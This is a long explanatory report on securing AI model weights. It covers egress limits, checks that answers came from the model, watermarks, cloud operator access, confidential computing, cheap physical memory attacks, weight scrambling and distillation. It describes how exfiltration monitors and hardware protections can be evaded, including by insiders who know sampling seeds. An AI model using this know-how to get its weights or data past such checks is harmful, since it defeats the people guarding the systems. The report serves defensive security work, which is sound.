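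A developer can reasonably plan for about 14-fold compression of 16-bit weights, but shouldn't treat 100-fold as established. The gain is smaller if the developer has already compressed the model for its own use. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size. Going from four bits per weight to 1.15 is only a 3.5-fold reduction. With that reduction, the theft in the example above would take 29 days, and the thief would have a 56% chance of finishing.

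The thief also has to compress the weights inside the developer's systems, which takes computing time that the formula leaves out. Running such a job might expose an outsider, but a researcher who runs large jobs every week could explain it more easily.

### Checking that the answers come from the model

A limit on outgoing data can't stop stolen data that fit within the volume allowed for customers. The next step for a developer that has to keep a public service open is to check that the model wrote the outgoing text.

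Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed a way to do this. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one with the help of random numbers. If the server records the starting value, or seed, for those numbers, a second server with the same model can repeat the choice. The procedure has three steps:

1. The gateway logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
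2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these answers at random and works out what the model should have written.
3. The security team investigates any differences that are too large to be accidental.

The second server can check all the tokens in a single pass, which takes much less computing than generating the answer again one token at a time. But the check can't require a perfect match, because tiny rounding differences between runs sometimes change which token scores highest. In the experiments, this left about 2% of tokens uncertain. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide the stolen data within that uncertainty.

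Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for a model with 30 billion weights, checking outgoing data would leave a thief less than 0.5% of the normal capacity for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The calculation assumes that the thief has not compromised the second server, can't alter the logs, can't predict which answers the system will check and has no physical access to the machines. An outside intruder might well meet these conditions, but an insider who helps to run the checking system might not. The second server also needs a complete copy of the weights, which the developer must protect too. Rinberg and colleagues say that the scheme isn't a sufficient defence on its own.

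Their original rule for raising an alarm also turned out to be hard to use. It judges each token separately, and even one false alarm in 10,000 tokens would produce about a dozen over 250 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a version that raised the alarm at the first token rated dangerous. It did so on nearly every series of 250 honest answers, and it missed a simulated theft by an attacker who didn't know the seed. (The earlier paper had left open how to combine the results for individual tokens, so this was one reading of it.)

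Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues proposed judging whole answers instead and accumulating evidence across answers. They set the threshold so that the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. That guarantee holds as long as the traffic and software stay similar to those used for calibration. On four models, the method caught every simulated theft by an attacker without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

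It did much worse against an attacker who knew the seed. At the highest leak rates tested, it always caught this attacker on two of the models but almost never did within 250 answers on the other two. This is a serious weakness against insiders, because an engineer who runs the servers is more likely than an outsider to know the seed.

The leaks that went undetected were very slow, at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief who controlled all of a terabyte of daily text would get about 1.9 gigabytes a day. Stealing one terabyte of weights would take around 530 days, or 38 if the thief could compress them 14-fold. A longer series of answers might expose the leak before then. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can slow the theft of a whole model but can't stop small secrets, such as an encryption key, from leaking.

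Anthropic, where Warr works, has begun to try this. On 19 October 2026, it reported that it had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also started signing all text its models send between internal systems, which shows whether anything altered the text on the way. Signing had already revealed one very rare fault, which turned out to be harmless.

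Finding a rare fault suggests that the signatures work as a reliability check, but it is little evidence of how well the prototype would catch a thief. Someone who controls the server that applies the signatures could sign altered text, so the developer also needs to check how the text was produced. Anthropic has not published the prototype's detection rate or the share of traffic it covers.

### Changing the weights themselves

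Brown and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the model. The first, training the model to make its weights harder to compress, raised the difficulty by only 3% to 10%, which is very little against a 14-fold reduction.

Brown and colleagues next considered rearranging the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. However, a thief can undo much of the rearrangement with standard mathematics. The researchers easily recovered a working version of a single layer, though recovering a whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the method isn't enough by itself.

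Brown and colleagues found watermarks the most promising. A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that encodes a message, in this case when and where the developer made the copy. Adding one took a tenth of a second on a single accelerator. They could still read the whole message without errors after the model had been trained on 1.2 million more tokens.

Watermarks could help against insiders, though they can't stop a theft. If every server and every approved copy has its own mark, investigators who later find a stolen model can tell which copy leaked. The access records for that copy may then narrow a list of 100 suspects to two or three. An employee who knows this might also decide against stealing the model.

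The developer can read the mark only from the weights file, not from the model's answers, so it first has to get hold of the stolen weights. The mark could help if someone posts the model online or the police seize a server, but it won't help if a foreign intelligence service runs the model privately.

The test was also less demanding than a real theft would be. Brown and colleagues marked one layer of one model and didn't deliberately try to remove the mark. They also used only about 1/800 as much further training as they used to repair the smaller compressed model. They didn't report testing whether a mark survives severe compression followed by repair, the method of theft that the rest of their paper describes. An insider who helps apply the marks may also know where they are.

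### Ways around the limit

An egress limit only counts data on the connections where the developer has installed it. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude a thief with physical access, who could copy the weights to a USB drive and carry them out. Greenblatt also lists smuggled storage devices among the remaining dangers, but thinks forcing attackers to use physical methods would be a big win. It would be for a company worried about hackers in another country, but employees and data-centre technicians are already in the building, so the company also has to control drives, ports and what people take out with them.

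Weights can also leave through approved transfers. A developer regularly has to copy its model to new data centres, and at 10 gigabytes a day, copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 days. The developer therefore needs an exception for its own deployments. Thiergart and colleagues would send anything above the limit on encrypted drives. The people who prepare the drives, carry them and hold the keys then need as much supervision as the network does. If the developer makes the exception in software instead, security depends heavily on the second approver, because a single approved transfer can contain the whole model.

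An administrator might raise the limit for an hour during an outage or a product launch, which could be long enough to copy the whole model. A hardware limit prevents this, but someone with access to the room could still replace the device or run a cable around it. The developer has to protect the equipment and keep a record of every physical connection, including temporary ones for repairs.

Finally, a thief may not need to take the weights out of the data centre. Greenblatt points out that someone who controls it could run the model there without supervision and take out only the answers. Greenblatt thinks this would probably be considerably less harmful than losing the weights, but could still cause huge problems. An egress limit would do little to stop it, because the answers are small enough to fit within the limit.

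## Can weights be kept from the cloud company that runs them?

A developer that rents its machines controls only the upper layers of software on them. The cloud company owns the servers and runs the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into several virtual machines. It also installs the firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware, and operates a control plane underneath the developer's own. The developer's segmentation doesn't restrict the cloud company, which can reach the machines without crossing the developer's boundaries.

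If the developer lets only three services connect to the machines that hold its weights, an intruder elsewhere on the network has to get past a gateway. But someone who controls the hypervisor needs no connection, because the hypervisor assigns memory to each virtual machine and can ordinarily read it. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI company's encrypted hosting service, an infrastructure provider can read everything in a host's memory unless confidential computing prevents it. The developer's gateway would have no record of the copying, and the developer's egress limit might not stop it, since the copy could leave over the cloud company's management network.

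The cloud's control plane is another way in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the white paper on hosted models discussed earlier, describes how operators can use the control plane to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's services, including their security policies. Technicians can also get physical access to the machines.

### Removing the staff's access

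A cloud company can design its servers so that its own employees cannot look inside them. The best-documented example is the Nitro System, which AWS, Amazon's cloud division, launched in 2017. It combines special hardware with a small hypervisor that has no all-powerful administrator account. AWS says that nobody can log in to a Nitro server, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or read its encrypted storage. Maintenance staff have a limited set of commands, none of which gives them customer data, and the system logs every command they use.

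This design makes repairs harder. When a rare fault appears, AWS engineers can't examine the affected server, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware.

AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group in late 2022 to review the design of its Nitro System, and Redford (2023) announced the results in *Public Report* the following May. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice-president Liguori lists seven claims that the review supported, including that no employee can log in to the underlying server, that no administrative command can reach customer content, and that no employee can put code directly onto a server. Liguori quotes NCC Group as finding no gaps "as a matter of design".

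A design review is useful evidence, but it can't show that every server in every data centre matches the design. This one is also more than three years old. AWS has since added ways to check. A presentation by AWS (2026) lists attestation for ordinary rented machines, introduced in 2025, and the Nitro Isolation Engine, introduced in 2026. The engine comes with a formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the software isolating virtual machines from each other meets its specification. The proof is stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion for the code it covers, but the customer still needs to know that the server is running that code.

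Nitro seems to be a strong defence against a single dishonest engineer, who has no login to misuse and can't install a modified hypervisor. It is weaker against Amazon as a company. Nitro servers run only software that AWS employees have written, tested, signed and released, so an executive who could direct all those people could in principle have them add a backdoor. This would require several accomplices and leave records, but AWS would hold those records.

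AWS also enforces the rules on its own technicians' physical access. According to its *Nitro System security in context*, staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach a data-centre floor, visitors must be escorted, and AWS routinely audits the entry logs. These are sensible rules for controlling technicians.

AWS has extended the approach to Mantle, the newer engine behind its Bedrock AI model service. In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS says that its operators have no technical means of seeing customer data and that signed attestation backs the parts of Mantle that handle model weights. LiteLLM's developer documentation, *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, lists Claude Mythos Preview among Mantle's models, so Anthropic has apparently put at least one restricted model on it. However, AWS's explicit promise about operators covers only customers' prompts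 and answers, and a model's owner would want the same promise for the weights.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need to trust the cloud company. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the operating system and hypervisor can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside this area, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

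A two-terabyte model would reach the accelerators like this:

1. The developer builds a loader, a program that can decrypt and run a model but contains no secrets. It also calculates the loader's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The cloud company starts the loader on a suitable server. During this measured start-up, the hardware records a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up.
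3. The hardware puts the hashes into an attestation document and signs it. The document also contains a new public key, whose private half stays in the protected area.
4. The developer's key service compares the hashes with those it has approved. If they match, it encrypts the model's decryption key with the new public key and sends it to the loader. The host passes the message on but can't open it.
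5. The loader fetches the encrypted weights and sends them to the accelerators over an encrypted link.
6. The accelerators decrypt the weights into memory that the host can't read, turn off debugging features and start to answer requests.

If an operator adds a line of code to the loader to copy the weights elsewhere, the loader's hash changes and the key service does not release the key. The operator can still copy the encrypted file, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief might store it for years, hoping to steal the key or break the encryption later.

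NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* sets a stricter standard for attestation, which must cover the CPU (the server's main processor), the accelerator, the firmware and the approved launch settings. The attestation must also include a fresh random number from the key service, so that an operator can't reuse an old attestation from a server that was once secure.

The fifth step is often the most complicated. In the strongest version, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, and the CPU passes along data it can't read. In a second version, the CPU decrypts the weights in its own protected area and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the developer relies on two protected areas, usually from two manufacturers. A third version attaches an ordinary accelerator to a protected CPU over an unencrypted link. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this version isn't fully secure.

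All of this protection can fail if the cloud company also runs the key service. The company would then hold both the key and the encrypted weights, and could bypass the release policy. Its key service is still the easiest choice, because it may already support attestation checks. Someone who took over the developer's administrator account could also edit the policy and decrypt the weights.

A developer can avoid the cloud company's key service by running its own on a machine it owns, but then has to build a secure service and protect the connection to it. It could also put the key service inside the protected area so that the key never leaves, which RAND effectively requires at SL4 and SL5. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a new server needs the weights.

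The developer also has to keep the list of approved loaders up to date. If an old version with a known flaw is still on the list, an operator could start that version, obtain the key legitimately and exploit the flaw.

### Who must the developer still trust?

Confidential computing removes the hypervisor and most of the cloud company's software from the list of things that can expose the weights. The developer still depends on:

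- the chip manufacturers, which design the protected areas, sign the firmware and guard the keys behind attestation
- everyone who can change the rules for releasing the decryption key
- the people who write and build the loader
- the suppliers of any outside code in the loader and of the tools that build it
- anyone who can physically tamper with the server

The build process needs particular care because a reviewer may approve harmless source code and then receive a program that does something else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source separately and check that the results are identical. The developer has little assurance that the loader won't leak the weights if only the cloud company builds it.

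The developer's own staff are still a risk too. Training, fine-tuning and research normally happen outside this system, so an engineer may be able to copy the weights before anyone encrypts them for the cloud. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy once the protected one is ready or training the model in a protected area from the start, so that even its owner never has direct access to the weights. The white paper leaves the design of confidential training to others.

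Much of the practical work on confidential inference also remains to be done. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. It says Microsoft and OpenAI are working to close the gap on Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic on AWS. Attestation has no common standard yet, which is awkward for developers that use several kinds of chip. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities, but didn't place it among the ten most cost-effective.

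### What the main chips offer

The protection depends on the accelerator, and the three main families differ a lot.

| Accelerator | Protection from the operator | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Attestation, encrypted links and restricted access to memory | Weights sit unencrypted in the accelerator's memory |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | One protected area across a full rack | Doesn't cover links between racks |
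| Amazon Trainium | Nitro servers, with no staff login | Amazon designs both the chip and the server |
| Google TPU | Protected areas in Google's own Private AI Compute service | Google designs both the chip and the server |

Nvidia's confidential mode is the best documented. Jain, Go and Mahajan explain in *CloakLM* (2026) that it encrypts data travelling between the CPU and the accelerator, and between accelerators in the same protected group. The accelerator protects its own memory with access controls rather than encryption, because it reads the model's weights constantly and decrypting them each time would be too slow.

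Jain and colleagues cite studies in which confidential computing made inference about 10% to 20% slower, and say that most inference runs without it. Nvidia's protection also doesn't extend to the ordinary network between racks, which is a further problem for a model that spans several of them. If even one machine running the model lacks confidential computing, the weights are no longer protected from end to end.

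The public evidence on Trainium is mostly about the server. Liguori calls Nitro the platform for all of AWS's modern rented machines, so Trainium servers presumably have the same restrictions on staff. Gekker and colleagues also list Trainium among the hardware that developers can already use for confidential computing. A server that blocks its operator's access may also protect an attached accelerator, but this is weaker than having protection built into the accelerator.

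There is less evidence for Google's TPUs. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs inside protected areas meant to hide users' data even from Google. Google built the service for its own models, so it doesn't show that another developer renting TPUs could hide its weights from Google. Anthropic uses all three families of chip, so a thief can target whichever copy of its weights is least protected.

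### When the operator also makes the chip

Amazon and Google both design AI accelerators, run them in their data centres and sell their own models. TechRepublic's *AWS re:Invent Day 2* lists Anthropic among the early users of Trainium3, which Amazon launched at the same conference as new AI models. When Claude runs on Trainium, a competitor designs the chip and operates the machine. This affects how easily a customer could detect the theft of its model, though whether a cloud company would ever want to steal one is a separate dispute.

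Attestation is most convincing when the company that signs it isn't the one under suspicion. To forge the evidence from an Nvidia accelerator in an Amazon data centre, an Amazon team would need a signing key from Nvidia, and perhaps another from the maker of the CPU. With Trainium, the proof that Amazon can't read the weights would come from Amazon's own hardware. The proof may well be true, and the engineers who guard the signing keys may work quite separately from those who build Amazon's models, but the customer has to trust Amazon about that separation.

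A developer could keep the decryption keys outside Amazon and ask independent experts to examine the chip, its firmware and the way Amazon guards its signing keys. It could also run its most sensitive model only on another company's chips. Switching chips might be expensive, because early customers of Amazon's Trainium3 reported cutting training and inference costs by up to half.

### Cheap attacks on protected memory

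In October 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing. Each used a small device placed between a server's CPU and its memory modules. The attacks defeated Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the CPU features that most confidential computing relies on.

| Attack | Equipment cost | What it defeated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with older DDR4 memory |
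| WireTap | Under $1,000 | SGX on DDR4 servers, including a key that signs attestation |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory |

All three attacks exploit the way these CPUs encrypt memory. Encrypting the same data at the same address always gives the same result, and the CPU doesn't check whether what it reads back is the latest version. Stronger methods exist, but they are slower on large memories. Since the weakness is in the hardware, a complete fix probably requires new chips.

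Losing an attestation key is more serious than losing a few pages of memory. A thief with the key can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is protected. The developer's key service then releases the decryption key to that machine, where the thief can read all the weights at full speed. TEE.fail describes a similar attack that used forged CPU evidence to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing without breaking into the accelerator.

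Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise these products will stop physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues say this is normal for commercial products and give Nvidia's as an example. The exclusion is reasonable when the customer trusts the data centre to keep strangers away from the servers, but much less so when the customer bought the protection because it doesn't fully trust the data centre. RAND's standard for SL4 and SL5 calls for protected areas that resist physical attacks, so products whose protection excludes such attacks don't meet it.

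Developers can limit the damage by accepting attestation only from a list of particular chips, so that a key extracted from a server elsewhere won't work. This gives little protection against the data centre's operator, whose chips have to be on the list. An operator's technician would still need time alone with a server, the skill to fit the device and some way to explain why the server stopped. The attacks make theft by one technician much more plausible than the sales material for these chips suggests, but nobody has shown that a frontier model can be stolen this way.

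Jain and colleagues describe two other physical routes to the weights. Hermes, an earlier attack, reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording unencrypted traffic between the CPU and the accelerator. In TunnelS, a neighbouring machine with a modified driver copied the accelerator's memory without interrupting the model.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, defends against attacks like these in software, without special hardware. Its premise is that a thief who copies raw memory also has to work out where each piece belongs. This is normally easy because software for running models stores the weights in large, continuous blocks, in the order the model uses them.

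CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order so the traffic doesn't reveal their sequence. It scatters each layer across the accelerator's physical memory in two-megabyte pages, and can reshuffle the pages later. It also fills the link to the accelerator with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it. The model still runs as usual because the accelerator keeps a map from the logical order to the physical one.

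Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights, running on Nvidia L40S accelerators. For the two models with reported figures, CloakLM cut the share of memory in continuous blocks from over 90% to below 3%. Without CloakLM, the researchers could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time.

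Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 10³⁵ different orders. The simulated thief tried one order after another, looking for one that made the model give a known correct answer, and no computer could try that many. But weights from the same part of a model may have similar statistical patterns, and software that recognised them could put pages together without trying every order. Jain and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, so they showed that CloakLM defeats a simple search, but not that the scrambled copy is useless.

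The evidence that these defenses work against recording devices is even weaker. Jain and colleagues had no such device, so they simulated the traffic it would capture. They tested a small image classifier instead of a language model. Scrambling reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing between its two categories. Adding meaningless traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over 8 minutes, so a thief could still finish quickly.

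CloakLM adds little delay. The extra traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 35.5 seconds to that of the largest, and each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. The models generated answers at normal speed as long as the reshuffles were at least 1,000 to 1,500 steps apart.

CloakLM's main limit here is that Jain and colleagues assume the hypervisor, the operating system and the drivers can be trusted. They acknowledge that anyone who controls these can read the map and undo the scrambling. In an ordinary rented virtual machine, the cloud company runs the hypervisor, so CloakLM may hinder a neighbouring customer or a technician with a recording device, but it doesn't stop the cloud company itself. Jain and colleagues recommend it as an addition to confidential computing and say they aim to make theft more expensive, not impossible.

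### What SL5 would demand of an accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues propose making the accelerator responsible for its own security, so that an attacker gains nothing by controlling the host machine. Besides the encrypted data paths and signed programs described earlier, they want each accelerator to have an identity key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Accelerators would use these keys to check one another before exchanging data, without relying on the host. Each accelerator would also check its firmware at start-up and reject any version the manufacturer hadn't signed.

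The cloud company could physically attack the chips, so tamper protection has to cover both the circuits that do the calculations and the memory beside them, which contain unencrypted weights. A chip that detects tampering might erase its secrets. The developer would test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery and inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays, because a backdoor added at the factory could bypass the other protections.

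Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so Thiergart and colleagues also specify enclosures for the racks. These weaken the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

No current commercial accelerator fully meets these demands. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell depends on a protected CPU to isolate memory and check code, the kind of dependence that the TEE.fail researchers exploited. Current products also don't prevent the composition attacks described earlier. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not rely on a trusted CPU and checks the order of operations in firmware, but it is a prototype.

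Developers can't add these features to chips they have already bought. Thiergart and colleagues urge them to negotiate with manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, years before delivery. The researchers say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time for their 2028 or 2029 target.

### A sealed box for the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. Banks already use similar sealed devices, called hardware security modules, to sign or decrypt messages without revealing the key. The weight module would take in prompts and return answers, but it would have no command for exporting the weights.

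The argument for the module is that a simpler device is easier to secure. A protected area on an ordinary chip depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. It would accept only the few instructions that inference requires, and would keep the weights in a write-once store, apart from the memory for prompts and answers. A separate monitor would check for invalid operations. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a limited device is secure, though such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary accelerator.

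A tamper-resistant device for running a model is much harder to build than a bank's security module, because it has to contain something close to a full accelerator. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing tamper resistance good enough to withstand a leading state would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete device to take several years. They suggest that it should reduce performance by less than 10%. The experts they consulted ranked the device eighth in importance, and it isn't among their ten most cost-effective priorities.

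Even with a perfect module, a thief could steal a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens, adding noise to the output and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they consider this an unsolved problem. The module would also cover only inference, at least at first, so the developer's researchers would still need the weights elsewhere for training and fine-tuning.

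Someone would also have to hold the keys that prove a module is genuine and allow weights to be loaded into it. In today's confidential computing, the chip manufacturer usually holds them. Gekker and colleagues think the modules may need a different arrangement and want developers to settle it early. If a cloud company both made the modules and held the keys, its customers would again depend on it to prove that it couldn't read their weights.

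## Where does the comparison with ordinary data security fail?

Companies developed most of these defences to protect other kinds of data. How well they protect weights depends on how closely weights resemble that data. Three useful comparisons are a customer database, a product's source code, and a signing key, the secret number that a software company uses to mark its updates as genuine.

| | Customer database | Source code | Signing key | Model weights |
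| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a partial copy | Each record is worth something | One file can reveal a method or a flaw | Usually none until nearly complete | Little until nearly complete |
| Can the owner undo the loss? | Partly: new card numbers, but no new birth dates | Partly: the owner can fix exposed flaws | Largely: the owner can replace the key | No |
| Use without exposure | Mostly: staff look up one record at a time | For customers, but engineers have to read it | Yes, inside a sealed device | For customers, but the machines have to read all of it |
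| People who need it | Many for single records, few for all of them | Most engineers | A few custodians | Dozens to hundreds |

Weights do fairly well on the first question. A thief with 1% of a database of ten million customers has 100,000 people's records to sell, while 1% of a two-terabyte model is 20 gigabytes of numbers that won't run. A thief might be able to repair a copy with small gaps by training it further, as with the compressed copies described earlier. On the other three questions, weights are harder to protect than a key, and in some ways harder than source code.

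### Nobody can recall a copy

When contractors obtained a key to several of Anthropic's models in April 2026, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A password or key works only while a server accepts it, so the owner can cancel it, which makes every stolen copy useless at once and stops the damage from the key itself. But the owner first has to notice the theft, which can take a while. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

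A developer has no equivalent for weights. A copy on the thief's machines runs without contacting the developer, and changing the encryption key protects only the copies the developer still has. The developer can ask websites to take down a public copy, but can do little about a private one.

Stolen source code is the closest comparison to stolen weights, because neither can be recalled, but source code takes more work to exploit. Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days reverse-engineering it to learn how the product worked and who supplied its parts. A company also keeps changing its code, so a thief's copy gradually stops matching the product. Someone who steals weights doesn't need to understand them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the thief can run and fine-tune the model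 immediately, without doing their own research.

A frontier model's weights also hold nearly all of its value in one file. A thief who copies them has most of what the developer's customers pay for, apart from the computing power. The theft of a bank's customer database is a serious loss, but it doesn't enable the thief to provide the bank's services.

### Why a sealed device suits a key

A company can keep its signing key in a sealed device for the key's whole life. To sign an update, an engineer sends the device a short fingerprint of the file, and the device returns a signature without revealing the key. The key can be as short as 32 bytes and the signature as short as 64 bytes, so the device needs very little memory and can work over a slow connection. A few devices can serve a whole company.

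Weights are about 60 billion times larger than that key, and the machine has to read them constantly. If a two-terabyte model uses every weight for every token and writes 50 tokens a second, its accelerators read 100 terabytes of weights a second. Many models read less because they use only some of their weights for each token, and one reading can serve many customers at once. Even so, the required rate is far higher than a bank's key device could handle.

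The number of machines is also a problem. If each instance of the model needs 16 accelerators, a service with 1,000 instances needs 16,000, each holding part of the weights in memory. To protect the weights as well as a signing key, the developer would have to seal every accelerator and the links between them, while still being able to cool the accelerators and replace those that fail. Protected memory is a partial substitute, with the weaknesses described in the previous section.

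Research makes weights even harder to seal, because fine-tuning and interpretability research require direct access to them, while nobody needs to study or improve a signing key. A developer could seal the copies that serve customers and leave research copies unsealed, but a thief on the research staff could then steal one of those.

A sealed device also protects a key well because signatures reveal almost nothing about the key. Cryptographers design signature schemes so that even someone who has collected millions of signatures can't forge another. A model's answers contain much more useful information, and a competitor can train its own model on them.

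### Where weights are easier to guard

Some of the differences help the developer. The best known is the large size of model weights, which makes it useful to limit outgoing data. Size alone doesn't prevent theft, since criminals whom Anthropic connects to the ShinyHunters group took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider. A company that routinely sends out large amounts of data may overlook a terabyte, whereas a well-run inference zone needs to send out little besides answers.

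People also have fewer reasons to move weights than other data. Support staff need customer records on their screens, and programmers usually want source code on their laptops, but nobody reads a trillion weights on a screen or pastes them into an email. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that RAND's SL2 requirements keep weights on servers and off laptops, which removes a group of possible attacks. A developer can also count the copies of its weights, which is difficult for a database whose contents people have copied into spreadsheets for years.

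A thief also needs hardware to run stolen weights. Anyone with a laptop can use a stolen customer list, but the model in the example above needs 16 accelerators to run one instance. This excludes many individuals, but not a government or a large company. A thief who only posts the weights publicly doesn't need the hardware, though whoever downloads them to run the model does.

The comparison with ordinary data holds best for the ways an attacker gets in. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours, using a method that doesn't depend on what the cloud contains. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, configuration mistakes and staff who fall for a trick. A developer that leaves these weaknesses in place will gain little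 from special protection for its weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a competitor copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, without access to its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and object only when others do it without permission. Segmentation does not prevent this copying because the requests come through the gateway the developer built for customers.

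Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba alone collected more than 151 million between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day.

The US government promised to act, though in May Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that its plan would worry the Chinese labs. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's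 awareness. They also said that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it.

The agencies base that last claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence that the companies wanted the data but weaker evidence of how much it helped. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, months after both models were first released.

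They recommend that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other and with cloud companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm customers whom a developer wrongly suspects.

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before and between its actions, so Anthropic summarises Claude's private reasoning and has a small model paraphrase much of the text that Claude writes between tool uses. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts of Claude's work. According to the blogger's digest of the August report, the defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

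In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that newer methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would still leave 1.5 million to 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. In its August report, Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if it collected roughly 10,000 transcripts and produced a real improvement. The figures aren't directly comparable because one transcript can contain many exchanges, but even at 50 exchanges per transcript, 1.5 million exchanges would make 30,000 transcripts.

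Distillers can also move to another target. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5 and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### How close do the copies come?

Anthropic says that distilled models "approach the capability frontier" but doesn't give the size of the gap. The blogger who summarized the August report considers Zhipu's GLM 5.3 as capable as Claude Mythos 5, but this is an opinion, and the blogger cites no test. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power. They credit distillation and other improvements.

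None of this separates the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own research. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that commentators exaggerate the role of distillation in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns scores. He thinks Chinese labs don't use the strongest models as teachers at that stage because it would cost too much and wouldn't help much. His argument doesn't apply to the simpler method of training on saved transcripts, which most of Anthropic's examples involve.

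A distilled copy is probably much worse than stolen weights, which reproduce the original exactly. The competitor needs a capable model to start from and has to pay for the training, and the quality of the result is limited by the answers it collects. The two are more alike in their potential for misuse. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, and that such a model can become more useful for biological or hacking work even if the transcripts contain little about either.

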